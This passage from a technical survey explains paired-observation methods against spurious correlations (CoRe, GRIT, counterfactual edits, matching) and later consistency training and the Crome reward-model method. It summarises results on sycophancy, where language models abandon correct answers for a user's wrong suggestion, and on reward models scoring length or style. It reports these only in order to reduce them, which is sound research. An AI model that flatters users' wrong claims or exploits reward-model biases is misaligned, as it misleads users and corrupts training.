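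Bai and colleagues study this problem for linear models on the fixed features of a pretrained network. They distinguish two requirements for a collection of pairs. Coverage means that the pairs vary in all the spurious directions that matter, and precision means that they don't lead the method to remove stable, predictive ones. In their model of noisy pairs, each difference is a purely spurious part plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $u u^\top$ over the spurious parts $u$, the expected penalty on the weights $w$ is proportional to

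$$\lambda\,\big(w^\top \Sigma\, w + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\big).$$

The noise therefore adds an ordinary penalty on the size of all the weights, including those on core features. At moderate $\lambda$ this may be harmless or even useful. Letting $\lambda$ grow without limit guarantees robustness when the repeats are exact, but when they are noisy it drives all the weights to zero, and the model gives every image the same output.

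Two pairs of bird photographs show how this happens. Suppose the measured shape changes slightly within each pair, so that the differences in shape, background and brightness are $(0.2, 10, 0)$ and $(-0.2, 10, 0)$. Averaged over the two birds, the penalty is

$$0.01\, w_1^2 + 25\, w_2^2 .$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty on using shape is negligible. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it is $10\,w_1^2$, while the penalty on using brightness is still zero because brightness never changed within a pair. If brightness happens to predict the class in training, the strong penalty on shape moves the model towards brightness. Noisy pairs that don't vary a spurious feature can therefore increase the model's reliance on it.

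The damage can be greater if core and style features change together. Suppose a waterbird's webbed feet are visible on land but hidden on water, and the shape feature falls from 2 to 1 as the background feature rises from −5 to 5. The model gives both images the same output if its weight on the background is a tenth of its weight on shape, since $2 - 0.5 = 1 + 0.5$. The penalty is then zero even though the model uses water as evidence for a waterbird, and more such pairs wouldn't help.

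As a remedy, Bai and colleagues propose GRIT (geometric robustness invariant training), which removes a limited number of directions instead of penalising all of them. It averages the products $\delta\delta^\top$ over all pair differences $\delta$, finds the $r$ directions in which the pairs differ most, and deletes them from the features before fitting a classifier. Validation data determine $r$. In the example with slightly noisy shapes, $r = 1$ removes the background completely and does not restrict the weight on shape. Once GRIT has selected a direction, the size of the variation along it has no further effect. If the mean squared differences in two directions are 4 and 1, or 9 and 1, GRIT with $r = 1$ removes the same direction in both cases, whereas a penalty like CoRe's would be more than twice as strong in that direction in the second case.

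Bai and colleagues proved that the leading directions are exactly the spurious ones if spurious and stable variation are uncorrelated across the pairs and the weakest spurious direction varies more than the strongest stable one. The waterbirds with hidden feet violate the first condition. Patients whose disease progressed between scans on the same machine would violate the second, because the disease would be the largest source of variation within a patient. GRIT would then delete the signal that the classifier needs.

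In their experiments on versions of Waterbirds and coloured digits with added pairs, GRIT had a higher mean accuracy than a penalty on output differences in 15 of 16 comparisons that used the same pairs. This agrees with their account of noisy pairs, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise because the two methods also treat directions with little variation differently. They tested coverage more directly on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with two spurious features, the background and an accompanying object. Combining pairs that changed the background with pairs that changed the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than either kind alone.

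## How many repeated observations are needed, and of what kind

In theory, CoRe needs at least as many grouped observations as there are style directions, but nobody can count the style directions in a set of photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiments, from 2017 to 2019, are a more practical guide. They used small convolutional networks on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, except for one test with features from Inception V3, a larger pretrained network. In the four tests below, a spurious feature predicted the class during training. The table gives the error on new images with the correlation reversed and with it unchanged, first for average-loss training and then with the CoRe penalty.

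| Task | Spurious feature | Training images | Grouped observations | Error, correlation reversed | Error, correlation unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 20,000 | 50 | 41% → 9% | 3% → 4% |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 16,982 | 500 | 38.5% → 24.1% | 2.0% → 5.9% |
| Man or woman, Inception features | Glasses | 16,982 | 500 | 30.3% → 21.7% | 5.5% → 5.9% |
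| Glasses or no glasses | Image quality | 20,000 | 5,000 | 65% → 28% | 2% → 13% |

The stick figures needed the fewest repeats. Their height is the core feature, but in the training images the children moved about and the adults stood almost still. Fifty pairs, each showing one figure in two postures, cut the error from 41% to 9% on images where the adults moved instead. Results were similar with 500 or 2,000 grouped observations. This fits the theory, because a figure's posture depends on only a few joint angles.

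With 20 grouped observations, the error varied widely between runs. All five runs used the same data, so the variation came from the training process and not from the choice of pairs. Each batch held 120 images, so at most 20 of the 167 batches in a pass through the data could contain a pair.

Photographs of faces vary in many more ways. In the gender test, most of the men in the training set wore glasses and most of the women didn't. A model that ignored glasses should have about the same error on both test sets. The errors differed by 37 percentage points with average-loss training and 18 with CoRe, so the network probably still used glasses to some extent. For the stick figures, the difference fell from 38 points to 5.

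Repeats can also come from very few people. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen made five small training sets from CelebA, each with about 290 photographs of ten people, and trained networks to detect glasses. They added no spurious feature, but one can arise by chance in such a small sample, for instance if the people with glasses are outdoors more often. CoRe lowered the mean error on new people from 22.0% to 17.9%, and the error on individual sets fell by about 2 to 7 percentage points.

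### The cost when the correlation holds

CoRe raised the error on data with an unchanged correlation in all four tests, because the model partly gave up a cue that still worked there. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the correlation will fail. If a share $p$ of future images resembles the reversed test set and the rest resembles the unchanged one, CoRe lowers the overall error when

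$$p > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost} + \text{gain}},$$

where the cost is the added error on unchanged data and the gain is the error removed on reversed data. The threshold is 21% in the gender test (3.9 points of cost against 14.5 of gain) and 23% in the image-quality test (11 against 37). For the stick figures it is only 3%.

With Inception features the threshold is about 4%, but this is partly because the baseline was less accurate to begin with. Logistic regression on those features had an error of 5.5% on unchanged data. With the penalty, it and the small network both had an error of 5.9%.

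### What should differ between the two pictures

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also compared two kinds of pair in the image-quality test, where they had compressed the portraits of people with glasses more heavily than the others. The error under the reversed correlation was 28% when they paired different photographs of the same person wearing glasses, and 13% when they paired each photograph with a recompressed copy of itself. Adding the copies did not improve average-loss training, because they all showed people with glasses at low quality and so preserved the correlation. The improvement therefore came from using the information about which images belonged together.

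Recompressed copies work better because they differ only in quality, whereas two ordinary photographs of a person may also differ in pose, lighting, expression and background. If quality and nine other properties contribute equally to the variance of the model's output within a pair, only a tenth of the penalty concerns quality. A penalty strong enough to suppress the use of quality will then also suppress the use of the other nine, and some of those may matter for the task. Turning the head, for example, changes how much of the glasses is visible. With recompressed copies the whole penalty falls on quality, so a strong penalty does less harm, but someone has to know beforehand that quality is the problem.

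Closely matched microscope images can reveal differences between scanners that are otherwise hidden. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 tissue slides on five machines and cut out 480 matching regions. When they plotted the colours and network features of all the images together, the five scanners overlapped heavily and seemed hardly to differ. They then plotted how each image differed from one reference scanner's image of the same tissue. The scanners now separated clearly in the network features, because variation between tissues no longer hid the differences between them.

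The images in a pair must also show the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found no gain under the reversed correlation when they grouped portraits by class alone, and penalising the variance over all images didn't help either. When brightness was the spurious feature, CoRe's advantage over average-loss training was much smaller with pairs of different people from the same class than with same-person pairs. Identifiers that often link the wrong people would presumably reduce the advantage too.

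### Repeats from only one class

In the gender test, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also varied the share of men among the 500 grouped observations while keeping the training set the same size. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Men among the grouped observations | Average-loss training, reversed | CoRe, reversed | CoRe, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.5 | 24.1 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 43.4 | 27.1 | 7.0 |
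| 90% | 47.6 | 30.6 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 49.0 | 29.6 | 9.4 |
| 99% | 50.1 | 32.9 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 49.4 | 35.7 | 10.1 |

With repeats of men only, CoRe's error under the reversed correlation was 35.7%, compared with 24.1% with balanced repeats. But the error of average-loss training, which ignores the identifiers, rose by almost as much. Much of the increase must therefore come from the change in the training images. One possible reason is that the repeats of women included some of the few photographs of women with glasses. The penalty reduced the error by 14.5 points with balanced repeats, by 13.7 with men only, and by more with mixes in between.

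Repeats from one class can therefore still help a good deal. They also helped in the image-quality test, where all the pairs showed people with glasses. This is expected in the linear model, which assumes that style affects both classes alike. Balanced repeats are still safer because they don't depend on that assumption, and in the gender test they also reduced performance on unchanged data the least.

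### Later tests with larger pretrained models

Bai and colleagues tested a similar penalty on fixed features from CLIP, a much larger network trained on images and their captions. They made 240 pairs for Waterbirds, each showing the same bird on land and on water. Every method trained on the same labelled images, including both members of each pair, but only the penalty used the links between them. It raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 66.8%. Group DRO, which used background labels instead of pairs, reached 79.8%, or 81.7% with the penalty added. The researchers chose the settings for every method using group labels on validation data.

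On UrbanCars, Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs throughout and varied how many changed the background and how many changed the accompanying object. The first row of the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of average-loss training, and the other rows give the accuracy with the penalty.

| Pairs changing the background | Pairs changing the object | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Worst group |
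|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 65.1 | 52.9 |
| 128 | 128 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| 0 | 256 | 54.7 | 80.2 | 42.6 |

Pairs that differed only in background greatly improved accuracy on cars with a mismatched background but lowered it on cars with a mismatched object. Suppressing one cue can increase reliance on the other, as it can in group DRO when only one of two spurious attributes is labelled.

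The advantage of mixing the two kinds of pair depended on having group labels for validation. When Bai and colleagues instead weighted the validation groups by their share of the training data, worst-group accuracy with the penalty was about 30% both for the even split and for background pairs alone. This selection method favoured very weak penalties, so the information in the pairs had little effect.

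More pairs don't necessarily make up for imprecise ones. Bai and colleagues also built a task from handwritten digits with two coloured cues, each of which matched the label in 95% of training images and was reversed in the test. They added random noise to the feature differences within pairs, so that noise made up about a third of the average squared difference. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the penalty and GRIT, their method that removes the directions in which pairs differ most.

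| Number of pairs | Penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.8 | 60.5 |
| 256 | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| 4,096 | 71.4 | 80.0 |

A model given the exact directions to ignore scored 80.3%. GRIT came close to that with 4,096 pairs, but the penalty did no better with 4,096 pairs than with 256. Extra pairs help to locate the spurious directions, but the noise adds a penalty on the core features however many pairs there are. The comparison may understate how well the penalty can perform, because with 4,096 pairs the best penalty strength was the highest one tested in nine of ten runs.

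The size of the change within pairs mattered even more. With 256 pairs, GRIT's accuracy was 75.9% when both cues changed equally strongly, but 3.4% when the second cue's average squared change was 1/64 of the first's. Both cues still changed within the pairs, but noise hid the second cue's smaller changes.

### Natural sources of repeated observations

Repeats are therefore useful only if the spurious feature varies noticeably within objects and the core feature stays the same. They should also cover the classes where possible. The first two conditions resemble the assumptions in the theory of learning from pairs of views. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors behind an image into content, which is the same in both views, and style, which may change. It gives conditions under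 which pairs of views provably identify the content. By this definition, a background that never changes between views is part of the content, even if it is spurious.

Video is a plentiful source of repeated observations, because many frames of a clip show the same object. Nearby frames also vary in ways that matter to a classifier. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) tested this on two video datasets with a stricter measure than earlier work, and found median accuracy drops of 16% and 10%. But a clip of a duck on a lake rarely also shows it on land, so its frames could teach a model to ignore blur or camera angle but would do little to teach it to ignore the background. Fast movement can also hide the duck's beak or feet, which changes the core feature too.

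Hospital archives often contain several X-rays of one patient. *MedAug* (2021) used patient numbers, study numbers and the direction of the view to choose pairs from CheXpert. *SCALP* (2021) paired two studies of the same patient only if they had the same disease label, which matches CoRe's rule that grouped observations share both class and identity. Without that rule, a pair might show a patient before and after falling ill, and a penalty on the difference would discourage the model from detecting the illness. (Both papers use the pairs for contrastive learning, which makes the features of paired images more alike, and not for CoRe's penalty.)

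Repeated X-rays of the same patient can reduce a model's reliance on positioning or exposure if these vary between visits. They can reduce its reliance on the hospital only if some patients were X-rayed at two or more hospitals without a change in their disease.

Tissue slides scanned on several machines meet the conditions better, because the tissue stays the same. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used such repeats with five large pretrained models to predict a genetic mutation in lung cancer. They trained the predictor on 1,144 slides from public collections and took the repeats from another 54 specimens, each scanned on six machines. An added loss pulled together the features of the same specimen on different scanners and pushed apart those of different specimens on the same scanner.

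On 224 new specimens, the variation in predictions between scanners, relative to their mean, fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the pretrained model. The AUC for predicting the mutation rose by 0.01 to 0.03. This is good evidence that a few dozen specimens can make a large model more consistent, but weaker evidence about spurious features, because Carloni and colleagues didn't test what happens when a correlation between scanner and mutation reverses.

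They did test which scanners to include. Agreement improved as they added scanner types, up to five, and three types were enough for a 27% improvement across all six test scanners. The least useful combinations most often included two Leica models, the AT2 and the GT450. A second scan adds little if the two machines produce nearly the same image, and Ryu and colleagues could not clearly separate the colours of these two scanners even when they compared images of the same tissue.

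To repeat a brain scan on different scanners, people have to travel between them. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) used data from a travelling-subjects study with ten sites in the United States. Such studies are expensive and usually small, according to the survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025). ON-Harmony, described in *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), is one of the most thorough. It scanned 20 people, each on at least six of eight scanners from three manufacturers, and later scanned 11 of them again at a centre of UK Biobank, a large British health study.

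The ON-Harmony participants were healthy volunteers, so a model that detects a brain disease would have repeats from only one class. The repeats could still help if changing the scanner affects scans of healthy and diseased brains in the same way, but that can't be checked with these data. Nine of the participants also had five extra scans on a single machine. Because the scanner stayed the same, differences between those scans indicate how much of the variation between machines is ordinary noise.

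## Creating the second observation by editing, augmentation or matching

Most datasets contain no second photograph or scan of the same object. Researchers can create one by altering the first image, or look for a substitute among other objects. Using natural repeats requires only an identifier for each object, but constructing a pair also requires deciding what may change and what must stay the same.

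An edit can either preserve the label or change it. If someone replaces the lake behind a waterbird with a forest, the label stays the same, and the model's output should too. Replacing the waterbird with a landbird while leaving the lake changes the label, so the output should also change.

### Pooling altered copies or linking them to their originals

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training images, such as rotated ones. Each copy usually serves only as one more labelled example. CoRe also pairs each copy with its original and penalises the model if its outputs for the two differ.

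Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared the two approaches on 10,000 handwritten digits, plus copies of 200 of them rotated by 35 to 70 degrees. On rotated test digits, the error was 22% with pooling and 10% with the CoRe penalty. (One figure caption gives the 22% as accuracy, but the main text gives it as error.) The copies make up 2% of the pooled data, so a model can get every rotated digit wrong and lose just two percentage points of training accuracy. The penalty has its own weight, so the user can choose how much the 200 pairs count. CoRe had the lower error on rotated digits for every number of copies tested, from 100 to 5,000.

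More copies would eventually have made pooling work in that experiment, but in another the copies could not help when pooled. The task was to tell elephants from horses, and the 1,850 training images included greyscale copies of 250 elephants. Since elephants are already grey, the copies left the link between colour and class intact, just as the recompressed portraits left the link between image quality and class intact. The penalty required the same output for an elephant and its greyscale copy, which discourages the use of colour whatever the label. The table gives the test errors.

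| Test images | Pooling | CoRe penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 24% | 30% |
| Grey horses and red-brown elephants | 53% | 30% |

CoRe's error was the same on both test sets, so the network had largely stopped using colour. Its error on ordinary images was six points higher than without CoRe. By the calculation used for the portraits, CoRe lowers the overall error if more than about a fifth of future images have the unusual colours.

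CoRe can still be interpreted as distributional robustness when someone makes the pairs by hand, but pairing elephant photos with greyscale copies gives no protection against a change of landscape. An alteration can also change the core feature. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a penalty on that pair would train the model to confuse the two digits.

### Choosing the worst copy

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, connect this kind of penalty to a worst-case objective. Let $G(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of image $x$, such as all its small rotations. The objective is

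$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x' \in G(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the model. This is DRO with an adversary who may replace each image by any version in its set, at no cost, but may not go outside the set.

A model that gives the same output for all versions of an image can provably reach the lowest worst-case loss, provided the sets of versions of different images don't overlap and the model is flexible enough. If a model gives different outputs within one set, the adversary can pick any of them, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss from using the best of those outputs for the whole set. Requiring equal outputs therefore doesn't raise the lowest achievable worst-case loss, and minimising average loss under that requirement solves the worst-case problem.

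A second theorem shows that the robust model also has the lowest possible average loss on ordinary data if the version of an image adds no information about the label beyond what the set provides. CoRe's higher errors on unchanged data are consistent with this, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. A real network that recognises glasses imperfectly can still predict better by also using image quality.

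Yang and colleagues experimented on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They rotated each test image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels, and counted the image as correct only if the model classified all 775 versions correctly. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, worst version | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, worst version |
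|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotations | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random versions | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random versions with penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
| Worst of ten versions | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of ten with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

On both datasets, using random versions with a penalty did slightly better than searching for the worst of ten versions without one, and it took less computation. The comparison slightly favours the penalty because Yang and colleagues chose its weight by worst-version accuracy on the test set, although they report that a wide range of weights worked. Rotation also had no spurious correlation with class, so the experiment tests whether models tolerate a known change, which is easier than ignoring a cue that predicts the label in training.

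### Text edited to change the label

For text, researchers have often asked people to make the other kind of edit, which changes the label and as little else as possible. The result is called counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), one task was to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Editors revised either the premise or the hypothesis so that the correct answer changed.

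Simple pooling works for such pairs because the unedited part now appears with more than one label. If every Waterbirds image were paired with an image of the other kind of bird on the same background, half of the images on each background would show waterbirds, and the background would not help predict the label. Training minimises average loss, without an uncertainty set. It resembles DRO only in that the data end up balanced, much as they do after group subsampling.

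The table shows how well models did on original and revised sentences, in per cent.

| Training data | Original sentences | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Originals and both revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
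| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

When training sets were held at 8,300 examples, including the revisions raised accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and lowered accuracy on the originals by about four points. Training on 500,000 original examples gave only 54.3% accuracy on revised premises, but it gave higher accuracy on revised hypotheses than training on the 8,300 examples that included revisions.

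How well editing protects against spurious features depends on whether the editors changed the premise or the hypothesis. Models often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, for instance from a negation word. When the premises are revised, each hypothesis appears with two different labels, so that guess fails. When the hypotheses are revised, the premise repeats but each new hypothesis has a single label, so a model can still ignore the premise. A model trained on the revised hypotheses was only 47.4% accurate on revised premises. The accuracy of a separate model given only hypotheses fell from 69% on the standard test to 44% after retraining on the originals and both kinds of revision.

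*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* describes what happens when editors change only some of the core features. It represents an edit as a shift in an example's features. An ideal edit shifts all the core features far enough to match the new label and leaves the spurious ones unchanged.

Suppose a positive film review contains two pieces of real evidence of the reviewer's opinion, the adjective "great" and the remark that the reviewer watched the film three times. It also names a director whose films usually get good reviews. An editor makes the review negative by replacing "great" with "terrible" and changes nothing else. In the table, 1 means positive and −1 means negative.

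| | Label | Adjective | Watched three times | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If editors treat every review this way, only the adjective still predicts the label in the pooled data. The other two features each match the label half the time, so the model learns to ignore the director, as intended, but also the fact that someone watched the film three times. On new reviews without an adjective that reveals the label, it may do worse than a model trained only on unedited reviews.

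The paper notes that such incomplete edits can be common when workers rely on simple patterns. These patterns can also create new shortcuts. For example, if workers usually insert "not" to change the label from "follows" to "contradicts", they strengthen the link between negation and contradiction that already misleads models on MultiNLI.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *NeuroCounterfactuals* by using a language model to write looser edits, which change more of the text while keeping it similar to the original. They report that adding these edits improved sentiment classification both on similar reviews and on other kinds of text, and in some settings improved it more than edits by people did. A larger edit is more likely to change all the core features, but also more likely to change the spurious ones, which should stay the same.

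### Matching different objects

When an example cannot be edited, a similar one may serve as the second observation. With chest X-rays from two hospitals, one might match each pneumonia patient at the first hospital with a similar pneumonia patient at the second, and penalise differences between the model's outputs or internal features for the two. This requires class and hospital labels, but does not require repeated observations of any patient or identifying the spurious feature.

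How accurate the matches must be depends on whether the spurious feature changes within every pair. Suppose the two rules from the bird example output 1 or −1, and the backgrounds within a pair are independent of each other. The background rule then gives different outputs in 9.5% of pairs. The bird rule gives the same output for two photographs of the same bird, but different outputs in 18% of pairs that show two random birds of the same class. If more than about 53% of the matches are wrong, the penalty is larger for the bird rule than for the background rule.

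If each pair instead contains one image on water and one on land, the background rule gives the two images different outputs. The penalty then favours the bird rule, even if images are matched at random within a class. Domain labels can therefore make up for poor matching, provided the spurious feature differs between the domains.

Random matches are still a problem when the domains also differ in a core feature. Suppose one hospital treats mostly severe pneumonia and the other mostly mild cases. Random pairs would usually combine a severe case with a mild one, so the penalty would discourage the model from using signs of severity as well as signs of the scanner. The patients would have to match on severity as well as diagnosis.

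A model can learn the matches itself. It starts with random pairs from the same class, trains its features to bring each pair together, replaces each match with the nearest example from the other hospital, and repeats. This works only if the early features are good enough. If they place patients with pacemakers near one another, the method will match patients by whether they have a pacemaker, and the penalty will not stop the model from using pacemakers to make predictions.

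Matching comes from work on applying models to new domains, and is usually used to learn features that stay the same across domains. It shares the paired penalty with CoRe, but generally has no uncertainty set that specifies how large a shift the model can withstand.

### What pairs can and cannot identify

In all these methods, pairs can separate core from spurious features only if they vary every spurious feature. The theory of von Kügelgen and colleagues explains why, since it counts an unchanging background as content.

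Counterfactual invariance is a related idea that defines the goal without referring to pairs. A model is counterfactually invariant to the background if its output for each image would have been the same with a different background. Comparing the model's outputs on paired images checks this directly. Without pairs, one can only check how the outputs are distributed across backgrounds, and the right check depends on how the labels arise.

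In Waterbirds, the kind of bird determines what the picture looks like, so a model that uses only the bird should give the same distribution of outputs on land and on water within each class. Its overall distributions should differ, because about 85% of the training images on water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. Such a model labels 78% of images on water and 11% of images on land as waterbirds, and a penalty on this difference would penalise it for correctly relying on the bird.

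The situation is different if the label comes from a person who reads a text and judges it, because the text then produces the label. If a spurious attribute, such as the writer's favourite phrases, is related to the label only through a common cause, and nobody selected the data by label, then a model that ignores the attribute should have the same overall distribution of outputs whatever the attribute's value. The within-class check could then penalise the correct model.

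Passing even the right check is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model ignores the background. The model could score half of the waterbirds higher on land than on water and the other half lower, without changing the distribution of scores. Comparing two versions of the same image would catch this, which is a reason to make pairs even when attribute labels are available.

### Images edited by a generative model

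Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the current model to decide which feature to edit. A counterfactual explainer, which is an image generator, makes a small change to an image to flip the model's prediction. As Delzer and Bender describe, comparing the edited image with the original shows which features the model uses. The method then adds edited images to the training data to remove the spurious correlation.

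For a classifier that relies on backgrounds, the smallest edit that changes the prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird" might replace the water with trees. The bird is still a waterbird, so the correct label for the new image is "waterbird". If the explainer had changed the bird itself, the correct label would be "landbird". A person or a second model has to decide whether the edit changed the bird or only the background, and this judgement provides the information needed to separate core from spurious features.

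If the edits succeeded on all 4,555 Waterbirds images with matching backgrounds, they would add 4,555 mismatched images to the 240 already there. The background would then be almost useless for predicting the bird. The new images could also fill empty groups, which reweighting cannot do. The method needs no attribute labels.

Delzer and Bender treat this method and group DRO as different approaches to the same problem, and find this method the most consistently effective of those they compared. Group DRO changes the objective, whereas this method changes the data and so gives no worst-case guarantee.

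The method can correct only the spurious features that the explainer reveals. After retraining, the model may rely on another spurious feature that the first round did not address, and correcting that takes another round. The generator must also be able to change one feature at a time. If it was trained on photographs in which forests nearly always contain landbirds, it may reshape the bird when it adds the trees, so that an image labelled "waterbird" shows something closer to a landbird.

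### Questions with and without a misleading cue

Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a fault known as sycophancy. Pairs are easy to make here because one can add a suggestion to any question without changing the question itself.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on such pairs in two ways. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain question, and then trains to produce that same answer when the question includes the suggestion. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations instead. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$, its loss is the average over positions and layers of

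$$\big\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{question with cue}) - h^{\text{initial}}_{t,l}(\text{plain question}) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The comparison covers only the text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts. The activations for the plain question come from the model before training and stay fixed. Keeping them fixed closes a loophole in CoRe, where a model can lower the penalty by shrinking both outputs towards zero.

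The training questions came from three question-answering datasets and included suggestions of wrong answers. The table shows results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its percentage accuracy on plain questions.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
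| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, both methods raised resistance by about 10 to 15 points, usually with little effect on accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with much higher resistance and gained only 3.2 points with BCT and 0.7 with ACT. Its accuracy on plain questions fell slightly.

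Irpan and colleagues trace their method to consistency regularisation, which trains image classifiers to give the same output for an image and its altered copy. Their method resembles CoRe in its use of pairs, where the question is the object and the cue is the style feature. However, they don't present it as distributional robustness or define an uncertainty set.

All the cues in their evaluation suggested wrong answers, so the scores can't show whether the models also learned to ignore correct suggestions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested correct suggestions too. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, matching the models' attention patterns, and reinforcement learning to make the suggested answer equally frequent with and without the cue.

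All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence, even on the same questions. Across all suggestion positions, the drop in following correct suggestions was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones, excluding BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the following of wrong suggestions. This follows from the design of the pairs, which requires the same answer with and without a suggestion and so treats the suggestion as irrelevant even when the user knows the answer. For questions the model can't answer alone, the suggestion may be the best evidence available.

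Gupta and colleagues tried to correct this by making BCT's target answers depend on whether the cue was right. That mostly weakened the whole effect, and neither of the two versions they tested learned to tell right cues from wrong ones.

The benefit also depended on the cue's position. In training, the cue always came before the question. When test cues came in the same place, every method reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions by at least 80%. When they came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method achieved a reduction of only 14% to 28%. Placing the training cues at several positions instead helped BCT with cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the reduction for cues at the start. Protection was weaker for other kinds of cue, such as worked examples with wrong answers. The pairs mainly suppressed reliance on what varied within them, as with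 the cars whose backgrounds changed but whose accompanying objects did not.

Not all of the improvement comes from the pairing. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own answers to questions without cues. This gave two thirds of BCT's reduction in cue-following on the kind of cue used in BCT's training. The same control made Llama follow cues more.

### Pairs of answers for reward models

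A reward model scores a language model's answers and usually learns from people's choices between two answers. It can learn to rely on spurious features such as length or formatting if the answers people prefer tend to be longer or neater. The obvious pair would be the same answer in two styles, which the reward model would be required to score equally.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a less direct design, called Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It adds two kinds of training pair, and neither requires anyone to list the spurious features. For the first kind, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind puts two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant there, so the reward model learns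 to treat them as a tie, whatever their length or style.

If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big] \approx \ln 2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}$$

for small $\Delta$. (The paper's combined formula has a minus sign in front of this term, which would reward large differences, but the accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to reduce them.) The variance of two scores is $\Delta^2/4$, so apart from a constant, the tie loss is half of CoRe's penalty for the pair. The two methods therefore apply nearly the same pressure to different pairs. CoRe's pairs share an object, while Crome's tied answers share only their irrelevance to the question.

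The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better of two answers higher. The base model is Gemma-2-9B, and RRM is an earlier augmentation method.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

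The gains are largest in safety and reasoning. They don't measure robustness to style alone, because the rewritten answers also teach the reward model more about quality. A closer test is reWordBench, which alters the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other two methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. However, its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity remained.

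Srivastava and colleagues present Crome as a causal method, in which the relation between real quality and reward is stable while other correlations may change. That resembles the distinction between core and spurious features, but Crome doesn't minimise a worst-case loss. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that editing one aspect of quality doesn't change the spurious features. In practice, a clearer answer may also be longer, and the tie pairs are partly meant to correct for that.

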